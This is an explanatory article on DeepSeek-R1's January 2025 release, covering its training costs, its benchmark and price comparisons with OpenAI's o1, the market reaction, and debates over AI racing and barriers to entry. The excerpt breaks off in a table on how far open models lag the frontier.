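# The DeepSeek-R1 shock of January 2025 and the pressure on leading AI labs to race

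## What happened in January 2025

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to generate its own. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it on 20 January 2025. It scored about as well in mathematics and competitive programming as o1, a model the American company OpenAI had introduced four months earlier, and DeepSeek charged roughly one twenty-seventh of OpenAI's price. A week after the release, American technology shares fell sharply, with the chipmaker Nvidia losing about 17 percent in a day. People began citing the model, which only specialists had been discussing, in a much larger debate about whether the leading American developers could still be careful without falling behind.

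### DeepSeek and its open weights

DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou, in eastern China. Liang Wenfeng founded it in July 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded in 2015. High-Flyer owned and funded DeepSeek, and had been buying Nvidia processors for AI work since at least 2021. It reportedly held 10,000 A100 chips before the United States restricted chip sales to China. So although DeepSeek was young and little known abroad, it had substantial money and computing power behind it. It also had less need than most young companies to sell anything, and in 2024 it described itself as a research outfit with no immediate plans to commercialise its work.

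DeepSeek released R1 as a free, open-weight model. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and R1 has 671 billion of them. Because DeepSeek published these numbers, anyone with enough hardware can run the model or change it. In its release notice, DeepSeek (2025) called R1 "fully open-source", which overstated its openness because the training data stayed private. But the weights came with the MIT licence, which is among the most permissive and allows commercial use and modification. DeepSeek also expressly invited distillation, which means training another model on R1's outputs, and published six smaller models that it had distilled from R1 itself. OpenAI kept the weights of o1 private and sold access to the model.

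### R1 and o1

People compared R1 with o1 because both are reasoning models. Unlike an ordinary language model, which starts on its answer at once, a reasoning model first writes a long series of intermediate steps, often called a chain of thought, in which it can try an approach, check it and drop it. OpenAI introduced o1 on 12 September 2024 in the post *Learning to reason with LLMs*. The company credited o1's ability to work this way to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results, and reported that o1 ranked in the 89th percentile on questions from Codeforces, a programming contest site.

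Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, explain how DeepSeek arrived at something similar. They started from the base version of DeepSeek-V3, the company's general model of the month before, and first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, without showing it any human examples of reasoning. For each question R1-Zero produced 16 answers. A program then marked them, comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or running code against test cases, and added a reward for keeping to the required format. Each answer's reward $r_i$ became a score relative to the rest of its group:

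$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Training made answers more likely if their score was positive and less likely if it was negative. In 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and its answers grew much longer.

R1-Zero's output, though, was hard to read and mixed Chinese and English. To make R1, Guo and colleagues went back to the base model, trained it on a few thousand readable examples and then applied reinforcement learning. They then trained the model on about 800,000 more samples and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness.

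DeepSeek claimed "performance on par with OpenAI-o1", and the claim holds for mathematics. R1 scored 79.8 percent on the AIME against 79.2 for o1, and 97.3 against 96.4 on MATH-500, another set of mathematical problems. Its Codeforces rating was 2029, close to o1's 2061. R1 was further behind on some other tests, trailing by four points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, by eight on a test of code editing, and by 17 on SimpleQA, which tests recall of facts (30.1 against 47.0). R1 leads on five of the eleven measures for which both models have a figure. The small gaps don't deserve much weight because DeepSeek did not run o1 itself. Access from mainland China was difficult, so it copied OpenAI's published scores.

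DeepSeek's researchers also list R1's weaknesses. It could not use tools such as search engines or calculators, and it was little better than V3 at software engineering. In a revised version of the paper, they rate the safety of the model by itself as moderate, comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o of May 2024. They warn that users can trick it into giving dangerous instructions, and that anyone who retrains a public model may remove its safeguards.

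### The sequence of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI introduces o1 and releases an early version, o1-preview |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek opens a preview of its own reasoning model, R1-Lite |
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3 |
| 10 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases its chatbot app |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 |
| 21 January 2025 | President Trump and company heads announce the Stargate Project |
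| 26–27 January 2025 | The app reaches first place in the US App Store |
| 27 January 2025 | Technology shares fall |

The main surprise was already visible in DeepSeek's November preview, R1-Lite. *Reasoning Revealed*, a newsletter report on the preview, said that it matched o1-preview on several mathematical and problem-solving tests and, unlike o1, displayed its reasoning steps. DeepSeek promised at the time to release the full model openly.

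The low-cost part of the story came from V3, a model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token (a word or piece of a word), which saves a great deal of computing (DeepSeek, 2024). DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding the research behind it. The press later attached this figure to R1.

OpenAI announced Stargate one day after R1's release, too soon for it to have been a response. *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) presented a new company that "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years" in US data centres for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion immediately. Its equity funders were OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, and construction had already begun in Texas. Fortune (2025) reported from the White House that SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi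 Son, spoke of $100 billion to start with and of $500 billion as a goal. OpenAI later said that it expected to exceed the January commitment. OpenAI and its partners had decided to build on this scale while hardly anyone outside the field had heard of DeepSeek.

Economy Middle East reported that DeepSeek's app reached the top of the US App Store on Sunday 26 January, up from 31st place a couple of days before. Kara Lee, an analyst at the app-data firm Sensor Tower, dated this to the Monday. The one-day difference matters only for the claim that the ranking caused the market fall. In a February post in *MMM*, Lee (2025) estimated that the app's average number of daily users grew by more than 700 percent in the week of 22 to 28 January, while ChatGPT's fell by 1 percent.

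### The price of using R1

Developers who build products on a language model usually access it through an API, which lets their software send text to the model, and they pay by the token. VentureBeat compared the prices of R1 and o1 in its report on the release. The table also includes V3's price from 8 February 2025 and the discounted rate for input that the server has recently processed and stored.

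| Model | Input, per million tokens | Stored input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | $15.00 | $7.50 | $60.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $0.55 | $0.14 | $2.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | $0.27 | $0.07 | $1.10 |

Output accounts for most of the cost of using a reasoning model, because the model generates so much text before it answers. A 1,000-token question that needs 10,000 tokens of output would cost about 62 cents with o1 and a little over 2 cents with R1.

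These prices don't show how much each company spent to run its model. DeepSeek may have run R1 very efficiently, accepted a thin margin, or sold at a loss to win users, and OpenAI may have charged much more for o1 than it cost to serve. The prices also don't show how much the models cost to create. In late January, people often assumed that R1 had been cheap to make because it was cheap to use, and the $5.6 million figure seemed to confirm this.

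### A week between release and reaction

Investors took a week to react to R1, which is odd if it was such important news. Specialists had noticed DeepSeek before R1 came out. On 25 December 2024, a day before the formal announcement of V3, the programmer Simon Willison was already testing the model and shared a coding leaderboard result that placed it second to o1 and ahead of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The next day he shared a comparison showing that V3 had taken 2.8 million hours of processor time to train, against 30.8 million for Llama 3 405B, Meta's large open-weight model. He also noted that DeepSeek would charge $1.10 per million output tokens where Anthropic charged $15, and called this "a dramatic new twist in the ongoing LLM pricing wars", provided that the quality was really equal.

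The low training cost and the low price were public before the New Year, and R1's scores were public from 20 January. Over the following week, DeepSeek reached a wider audience. Economy Middle East, citing Sensor Tower, reported that more than 80 percent of the app's downloads had come in the previous seven days. Few fund managers follow coding leaderboards, but anyone could see a Chinese chatbot ranked above ChatGPT in an app store. Reuters' *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* (2025) presented the ranking as a blow to common views about American primacy in AI and about the export controls meant to protect it.

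Reuters described the DeepSeek app as running on V3. R1 was also available in the app through a separate "deep thinking" mode, according to Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*. It is unclear how many new users turned that mode on, so some of the people R1 had supposedly astonished may never have used it.

Attention most likely explains the delay, but the timing does not prove that the app's rise moved share prices, since a weekend of press coverage could have caused both. Still, according to Lee, the market fell as investors reacted to "news" that DeepSeek had built its chatbot at a fraction of the American cost, which specialists had known for a month. The belief about DeepSeek that spread on 27 January therefore came well after the facts behind it. This matters for any claim about racing, because a lab's managers respond to what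 they, their investors and their government believe about its rivals.

### The argument that R1 sped up the race

From these events one can build a case that R1 made the development of AI more hurried and more dangerous. It runs as a chain:

1. DeepSeek reported a very low cost for a model close to the frontier, the level of the most capable models at the time.
2. Investors, officials and rival developers concluded that entry had become cheap: the money and chips that had kept newcomers out no longer would.
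3. That belief put pressure on the incumbent labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), which now had to expect close competitors, and more of them.
4. Under this pressure the labs moved faster and took less care, bringing releases forward or shortening the tests that precede them.
5. Restraint, in the sense of deliberately delaying or limiting AI for the sake of safety, became harder to defend, because a lab or a country that waited would only hand its place to someone less scrupulous.

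DeepSeek's figure could put pressure on the leading labs even if people misunderstood it. If everyone wrongly believes that a frontier model costs $5.6 million, the incumbents face real pressure, at least until somebody corrects the mistake. Entry might also have become cheaper without any lab changing its conduct.

It is hardest to establish that the pressure changed what labs did. A lab that released a model in early February 2025 had very probably been working on it since the previous year, and its managers had good reason to present an already planned release as a quick response to DeepSeek. To attribute the lab's haste to R1, one has to show that the lab would have moved more slowly without it.

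The change of administration also makes it hard to tell how much DeepSeek influenced US policy. Donald Trump took office on the day R1 appeared and signed executive orders on AI within the week, before the market moved. An official who spoke against restraint that February might have been responding to DeepSeek or carrying out a policy that predated the shock.

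## What the reported training cost measured

The $5.576 million that impressed so many people in late January 2025 was the cost of the computing time for V3's final training run. It did not include the earlier research, trial runs, staff and chips that went into developing V3, or whatever DeepSeek spent on turning V3 into R1.

### How DeepSeek arrived at the figure

DeepSeek set out the whole sum in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It counted in GPU hours, a GPU hour being one hour's work by one graphics processor, in this case Nvidia's H800. Nvidia made the H800 to comply with US export rules. It computes as fast as the better-known H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. Training took 180,000 GPU hours for every trillion tokens, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion:

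$$180{,}000 \times 14.8 = 2{,}664{,}000$$

DeepSeek then spent 119,000 hours on extending the amount of text V3 can handle at once, and 5,000 on post-training, which turns a model that merely continues a text into one that answers questions. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, this gives the famous total:

$$(2{,}664{,}000 + 119{,}000 + 5{,}000) \times \$2 = \$5{,}576{,}000$$

The rent is hypothetical, because DeepSeek trained the model on its own cluster of 2,048 H800s. The cluster took 3.7 days to process each trillion tokens and about eight weeks to complete all the training. Data Center Dynamics pointed out that the company did not rent the servers and that this was not its only training run. Two dollars an hour is still a sensible price. In *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, Press (2025) put the capital cost of a GPU at $10,000 a year, or about $1.14 an hour, and thought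 that operating costs might add another 50 to 100 percent, for a total of $1.71 to $2.28 an hour.

Press, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, also checked the reported GPU hours. He put V3's published dimensions and the reported amount of training text into standard formulas for the computation that training requires and got about 2.5 million GPU hours, close to DeepSeek's 2.8 million. The check assumes that those inputs are accurate. Dario Amodei took DeepSeek's figure at face value in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from late January 2025, though he noted that outsiders can verify the model's size but not the number of tokens used to train it.

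Right after giving the figure, DeepSeek stated its main limit, which is that it covers only the official training of V3, "excluding the costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments". (In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or change one component and train again to see whether it matters.) A less obvious omission is the training of an early R1-series model, which DeepSeek distilled during post-training to improve V3's reasoning. The 5,000 hours reported for post-training can hardly include training that model, since R1 itself took nearly thirty times as many hours.

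### The later figure for R1

In January 2025 DeepSeek gave no training cost for R1. It did so in September, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). The revised *DeepSeek-R1* has the same breakdown, again at $2 an hour. Put together with V3's costs, it looks like this:

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
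|---|---|---|
| V3: main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: longer context | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating example data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The R1 stage cost $294,000, about 5 percent of what V3 cost. DeepSeek used 512 H800 chips for 198 hours to train R1-Zero and for roughly 80 hours to train R1. The $294,000 doesn't include DeepSeek's earlier tests of the method on a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model, which used older A100 chips.

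The new figure caused further confusion. Reuters reported, in a story carried by CTV News, that DeepSeek had spent $294,000 on training R1, "much lower than figures reported for U.S. rivals". This compares the last stage of one model's training with the complete training of others. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* did mention that the $294,000 came on top of about $6 million for the base model. The research organisation Epoch AI had already complained, when R1 was new, that people kept mixing up the model's two phases of training.

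The disclosure also settles a disagreement from January, as far as a self-reported number can. In *DeepSeek Debates*, a report by the chip-industry analysts SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) suspected that DeepSeek had kept quiet about R1's computing because the amount would reveal more chips than it had claimed. Amodei guessed that R1 had probably been very cheap to make once V3 existed. If the hours DeepSeek reported are correct, Amodei was right, because using 512 chips for less than twelve days is a small job for a company that owned at least four times as many.

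### Rent, purchase and the company's outlay

How much V3 cost depends on what one counts as paying for it. The same run appears below in three ledgers.

| Ledger | What it counts | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | 2.788 million GPU hours at $2 | $5.6 million |
| Purchase | The 2,048 chips, or the servers containing them | about $41–66 million |
| Company outlay | Servers and operating costs for everything DeepSeek and High-Flyer are thought to use | about $2.5 billion |

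The purchase figure is a rough calculation because DeepSeek hasn't published what it paid. Amodei valued 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100 and H800, at around $1 billion. That is about $20,000 a chip, or $41 million for the cluster of 2,048. Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek spent about $1.6 billion on servers. Divided among the same 50,000 chips, that spending comes to about $32,000 a chip, or $66 million for the cluster.

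DeepSeek still had the chips after training V3, so their purchase price of $41 million or more was not the cost of the training run. If the chips stay useful for four years, eight weeks of training used up about 4 percent of their life, worth roughly $1.6 to $2.5 million before electricity and staff. The rental and purchase figures are therefore compatible. The purchase price matters to a company that has to find the money before it can start, and the rental figure to one that can rent or already owns a cluster.

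The third ledger rests almost entirely on Patel and colleagues. They believed that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, with many more H20s (a chip less suited to training) on order. They added $944 million in operating costs to the $1.6 billion for servers. They referred readers to SemiAnalysis's own model of the accelerator market for details of the chip count, so the estimate is difficult to check from outside. They wrote that they were "confident" DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on hardware over its history, but only that they "believe" it had access to 50,000 chips. Amodei used the same count and warned that nobody could be certain it was true.

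Even if the estimate is exactly right, it is not what V3 cost to develop, because DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared the chips and also used them for financial trading, serving users and other research. The $5.6 million figure is not the full cost either. The development cost lies somewhere between the two, and outsiders have little evidence to narrow the range. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* found estimates from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars.

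Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* compared OpenAI with two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their research spending in January 2026 as they prepared to sell shares. At all three, final runs accounted for less than half of spending on research and development (R&D) computing. If DeepSeek resembled them, its total R&D computing cost more than twice as much as its final runs, not counting salaries. MiniMax's spending fit the idea that a company learning from the leaders needs fewer experiments of its own, but Z.ai's did not, and Epoch AI drew no conclusion from so few cases.

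The $5.576 million reported for V3 excludes the time and computing spent developing multi-head latent attention, a technique the model depends on. DeepSeek had introduced the technique with its previous model, V2, in mid-2024. According to Patel and colleagues, a whole team worked on it for several months.

DeepSeek has confirmed that it used 2,048 H800s to train V3, 512 H800s to train R1, and A100s in preparatory work. The Decoder reported that Nvidia confirmed the H800s for R1 had arrived before US restrictions covered them. DeepSeek has not confirmed the figure of 50,000 Hopper chips, or that they include H100s, which it could not have bought legally. It has also not confirmed any total for its spending.

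### What saved computing

V3's final training run was cheap by the standards of its time, for reasons that are mostly public. The most important is V3's mixture-of-experts design. In an ordinary, or dense, model, every token passes through all the parameters. DeepSeek instead divided large parts of V3 into many small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. For each token, the model scores the experts, picks those with the highest scores and combines their outputs. Some additional experts process every token.

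During training, such models tend to send nearly all the work to a few experts, while the others learn little. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek's solution was to choose experts by $s_i + b_i$, where $b_i$ is a correction that goes down a little after each training step if expert $i$ was overused and up if it was underused. The correction affects only the choice of experts, and the weight of each expert's output still depends on $s_i$ alone.

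The other two savings are easier to describe:

- **Compressed attention memory.** A language model stores data about every earlier token so that it can refer back to them, and this store grows with the length of the text. With multi-head latent attention, V3 keeps a short compressed version. Patel and colleagues put the reduction at about 93 percent. It mainly makes the model cheaper to use, although it probably helped with R1's training too, since reinforcement learning involves generating huge numbers of long answers.
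- **8-bit arithmetic.** DeepSeek did much of V3's training with numbers that take up 8 bits instead of the more usual 16, which speeds up the calculation and needs less memory. DeepSeek described this as the first demonstration on an extremely large model. According to Patel and colleagues, leading American labs had been doing it for some time.

DeepSeek's engineers also scheduled the work so that chips could calculate while data moved between them, which matters a lot with connections as slow as the H800's.

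Llama 3.1 405B, the Meta model in the comparison that Willison shared, took eleven times as many GPU hours as V3. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, treated this as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method reduces the computation needed for equal performance:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{C_{\text{baseline}}}{C_{\text{efficient}}} \approx \frac{30.84}{2.788} \approx 11$$

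They warned that the two models were trained on different chips and differ in other techniques besides the mixture of experts. They put more trust in an earlier controlled experiment, in which a mixture-of-experts model trained about seven times faster than a dense one.

Still, the design seems to explain nearly all of the gap. Llama is a dense model that uses all 405 billion parameters for every token, while V3 uses 37 billion. Willison noted that both trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule, computation grows with active parameters times training data, so Llama needed eleven times as much, which is also the ratio of GPU hours. V3's 8-bit arithmetic should have made the gap larger, so something must have slowed its training, perhaps the data traffic between experts on different chips.

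The gap often looks much wider in dollars. Marco Taboga's *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) compares DeepSeek's figures with widely cited estimates from Stanford's AI Index: $79 million for GPT-4, $170 million for Llama 3.1 405B and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. By these figures, Llama cost thirty times as much as V3. But at the $2 an hour DeepSeek used, Llama's run would have cost about $62 million, or about eleven times as much as V3. Most of the difference between the two ratios comes from pricing Meta's computing at $5.50 an hour and DeepSeek's at $2.

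### Whether V3 was cheaper than the trend

Amodei accepted that V3 had been cheap to train but argued that this was to be expected. He is chief executive of Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, and he was writing mainly to defend export controls on chips, so he had two reasons to play the achievement down. But unlike outsiders, he knew what Anthropic had paid to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model of roughly V3's class. He wrote that it cost "a few $10M's" and denied rumours that Anthropic had used a larger, more expensive model in training it.

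He argued that researchers constantly find ways to get the same performance from less computing, and guessed that this cut the cost of a given level of capability by a factor of about four a year. Sonnet was 9 to 12 months old, so a model equal to it should by then have cost a quarter to a third as much. He judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet, by an amount worth another factor of two in training cost. Taking the higher figure for the yearly savings, a model that cost an eighth as much as Sonnet would be "totally normal". In his view, the new development was that a Chinese company had been the first to show the expected reduction.

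Amodei added that companies spend such savings on training better models rather than keeping them, because a better model is worth so much. This part of his argument has held up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that the computing used for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, even as the amount needed for any fixed level of performance has dropped.

The claim that V3 was on trend is weaker. V3's $5.576 million is an eighth of Sonnet's cost only if Sonnet cost about $45 million, and "a few $10M's" might well mean less, which is presumably why Amodei thought V3 was "on-trend at best". But he applied a full year's reduction, although by his own account V3 was trained only 7 to 10 months after Sonnet. At fourfold a year, costs fall by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 in that time.

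The factor of two for quality is also a judgement, which Amodei supported partly with Anthropic's internal tests. DeepSeek's published comparison with the October 2024 version of Sonnet shows mixed results. V3 solved 42.0 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of practical software engineering, against Sonnet's 50.8 percent, and it also scored lower on graduate-level science questions. In mathematics it was far ahead, with 39.2 percent on the AIME against 16.0 percent. Amodei's factor of two is therefore more plausible for coding than for mathematics.

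And the yearly rate is itself uncertain. Amodei's own team had estimated 1.68 a year in 2020, for algorithms alone, and he thought that progress had since sped up. Newer work hasn't pinned it down:

- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year, taken from a 2024 study.
- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched the capabilities of earlier ones with less computing. The reductions ran from 2 to 400 times a year with a median of about 10, from so few cases that the paper itself describes the method as "quite unreliable".

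These rates cover computing but not falling hardware prices, which would add little over a few months. The next table applies the rates to the 7 to 10 months between Sonnet and V3. The last two columns give the training cost for Sonnet that would put V3 on trend. If Sonnet cost more than that, V3 was cheaper than the trend predicts.

| Yearly reduction | Reduction in 7–10 months | Sonnet's price if V3 was worse by a factor of two | Sonnet's price if V3 was equally good |
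|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5–1.8 times | $17–20 million | $8–10 million |
| 4 times (Amodei) | 2.2–3.2 times | $25–35 million | $13–18 million |
| 6 times | 2.8–4.5 times | $32–50 million | $16–25 million |
| 10 times | 3.8–6.8 times | $43–76 million | $21–38 million |

If Sonnet cost, say, $30 million to train, V3 was on trend under both of Amodei's assumptions. If V3 was as good as Sonnet, it beat a trend of costs falling fourfold a year and roughly matched a tenfold one. It beat a twofold trend however one judges its quality. Amodei's claim that V3 was on trend is therefore a reasonable reading of the evidence, but he was too sure of it.

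Efficiency may not even improve at a steady rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most past gains came from a few changes. At the amounts of computing common in 2023, the switch from an older kind of network to the transformer, which language models now use, accounted for 72 percent of the measured gains on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. The gains also depended heavily on scale. All the innovations tested made small models only about eight times more efficient, compared with an estimated 3,360 times for large ones. If progress comes in jumps like these, a yearly rate averaged over several years is a poor guide to what a model should cost at a particular time.

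If V3 was as good as Sonnet, contrary to Amodei's view, and Sonnet cost $30 million to train, then V3 should have cost $9 to $13 million if costs were falling fourfold a year. DeepSeek would have reached V3's reported cost five to eight months early. If costs were only halving each year, it would have been more than a year and a half early.

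## Whether the barriers to entry had fallen

V3's low training cost did not by itself mean that newcomers could now compete with the leading labs. An entry barrier is a cost or scarce input that a newcomer must overcome to compete with established developers, and the price of a final training run is only one such cost. The freelance journalist Garrison Lovely described the story that spread after the market fell: a small Chinese company had matched billion-dollar American models for mere millions. The story treats four achievements as one:

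- Matching a model that already exists. DeepSeek did this with o1, at least in mathematics, four months after OpenAI released o1-preview.
- Reaching the frontier first. DeepSeek did not do this. OpenAI had even announced o1's successor, o3, a month before R1 came out.
- Serving a model to millions of people. This takes large numbers of chips long after training is over, and R1's test scores are no evidence about it.
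- Staying at the frontier through the next generation. A single release could not settle this.

### Reasoning for $450

Matching an existing model looked easiest in university labs. NovaSky, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The team trained it on 17,000 correct answers to mathematics and coding problems, generated by Alibaba's reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview. NovaSky's *Sky-T1-32B-Preview* (2025) reports performance on a par with o1-preview in both subjects, and the team's post, *Sky-T1*, puts the cost at less than $450. The project dates from 9 January 2025 or earlier, so low-cost copying of reasoning models began at least eleven days before DeepSeek released R1.

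The $450 paid only for the last step. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, note that Alibaba trained the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens. If the 32-billion version had the same amount of text, it was about as demanding to train as V3, by the usual rule of active parameters times training data:

$$\frac{32 \times 18}{37 \times 14.8} \approx 1.05$$

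At DeepSeek's $2 an hour, and with equally efficient training, that would cost about $5.6 million, roughly 12,000 times what the Berkeley team spent.

Another Berkeley project, *TinyZero* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), copied DeepSeek's method more directly. It applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5 base models, as DeepSeek had done with V3 to make R1-Zero. The models trained only on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, so a program could check every answer. Tom's Hardware's *AI research team claims to reproduce DeepSeek core technologies for $30* reported Pan's claim that a model with 3 billion parameters learned to search for solutions and check its own work. The headline was fair about the training method, but a small model that plays Countdown cannot replace R1.

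Both projects are good evidence that the reasoning stage was cheap and easy to copy, but little evidence that anyone could do without an expensive base model. That expense may not matter to somebody who can download a base model for free. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments, describes training from scratch as potentially prohibitive. It considers adapting an open model far more cost-efficient, and doing so still leaves the government in full control of the adapted weights.

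R1 made this route more attractive. The six small models that DeepSeek distilled from it kept much of its ability, depending on their size. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives AIME scores of 72.6 percent for the version with 32 billion parameters, 55.5 for 7 billion and 28.9 for 1.5 billion, against 79.8 for R1. After January 2025, an organisation with modest means could own a good reasoning model, though it still could not have built R1.

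### What DeepSeek had to start with

DeepSeek was an unusual newcomer that trained its own base model. Amodei guessed that if it really had 50,000 Hopper chips, the major American AI companies had only two or three times as many. He concluded that DeepSeek was "not substantially more resource-constrained" than they were.

Sanderson and colleagues quote DeepSeek's founder as saying that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". This is believable because a hedge fund was funding the company, though anyone in his position would naturally complain about export controls. If he was right, outsiders could learn little about DeepSeek's main barrier from a low training cost in dollars, because a company with plenty of money can still be unable to buy the best chips legally.

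DeepSeek's published methods might have helped others to follow, but its central design, mixture-of-experts, was most useful to developers that already had a lot of computing power, including the incumbent labs. Sanderson and colleagues distinguish techniques that save computing at any scale from those that help mainly in large models, and they put mixture-of-experts in the latter group. Its benefits are greatest when training takes more than roughly $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations, and V3 took about thirty times that. In their own experiments with small models, the scale-independent techniques gave a combined gain of up to 3.5 times, while the scale-dependent ones made the smallest models worse.

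Followers do have one advantage in knowing that a result is possible. *Keeping up with the GPTs* compares this to the four-minute mile. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release, and several labs followed o1 within months. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations and guesses, very tentatively, that o1 took ten times as many.

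None of this puts a follower ahead. A lab that copies a method has to start a new training run, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime. Leaders can copy too, especially from a rival that publishes its methods. To overtake them, a lab with less computing power would have to find better methods faster than they do. Having less computing power may push it to take risks that pay off, but it also limits how many ideas the lab can test. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, with Chinese models trailing by an average of seven months and never by less than four.

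### Serving the users

A developer can come close to the frontier and still run short of computing power, as another Chinese company did in July 2026. Moonshot AI, based in Beijing, released Kimi K3 on 16 July, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, four times as many as R1. It ranked third on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Within days, according to Taboga, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand exceeded its serving capacity.

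K3 was also slow. It generated about 33 tokens a second, less than half the speed of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and used about twice as many tokens as the typical model on the same tests. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, nearly seven times R1's original price, so K3 was a serious competitor for reasons other than a low price. Moonshot was not a low-budget developer either, and was reportedly seeking a stock-market valuation of about $30 billion.

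The shortage limited Moonshot's sales, but it need not limit the spread of an open-weight model as much, since any company with enough chips can host one. Cloutier and colleagues report that one hosting company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March 2026. An incumbent lab can therefore lose customers to a model even when the model's developer lacks the capacity to serve them.

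Customers do not switch just because a cheaper model is nearly as good. Taboga cites a study of OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can easily change models. Between May and September 2025, closed models handled about 80 percent of its traffic, even though open models performed about 90 percent as well at around a sixth of the price. Reliability, existing integrations and legal guarantees all favour an established supplier. This advantage has since weakened. Taboga estimates that the share of OpenRouter's traffic going to the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64 percent in the week of R1's release to 23 percent in July 2026. That fall is too large to dismiss, although OpenRouter is not typical of the market, as most people who use Claude do so elsewhere.

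### Amodei's "crossover point"

In his essay, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* dates to 29 January 2025, Amodei argued that R1 made entry look easy because reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that everyone was still spending little on it. Going from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains, he wrote, so for the moment any company with a strong base model could produce a good reasoning model. He called this a "crossover point" and expected it to pass quickly, because companies were already working to raise spending on this stage of training to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

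His description of early 2025 was accurate. The $294,000 that DeepSeek later reported for R1's reasoning stage is between his two figures, and the Berkeley projects also fit his description. There is more reason to doubt his prediction. The Hugging Face post *Anthropic CEO* pointed out that Anthropic had no reasoning model at the time, which gave him a reason to make such models sound unimportant. Still, he told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek was perhaps joining the small group of companies able to train frontier models, and he called that a milestone.

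If reasoning models had soon become too expensive for most companies, open-weight models should have fallen well behind. Epoch AI has measured the gap several times, mostly with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The table adds a figure based on the Artificial Analysis index, from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026).

| What was compared | Period or date | Lag of open models |
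|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI's index | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI's index, stricter test | January to May 2026 | 6 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 only | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Cyber capabilities | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

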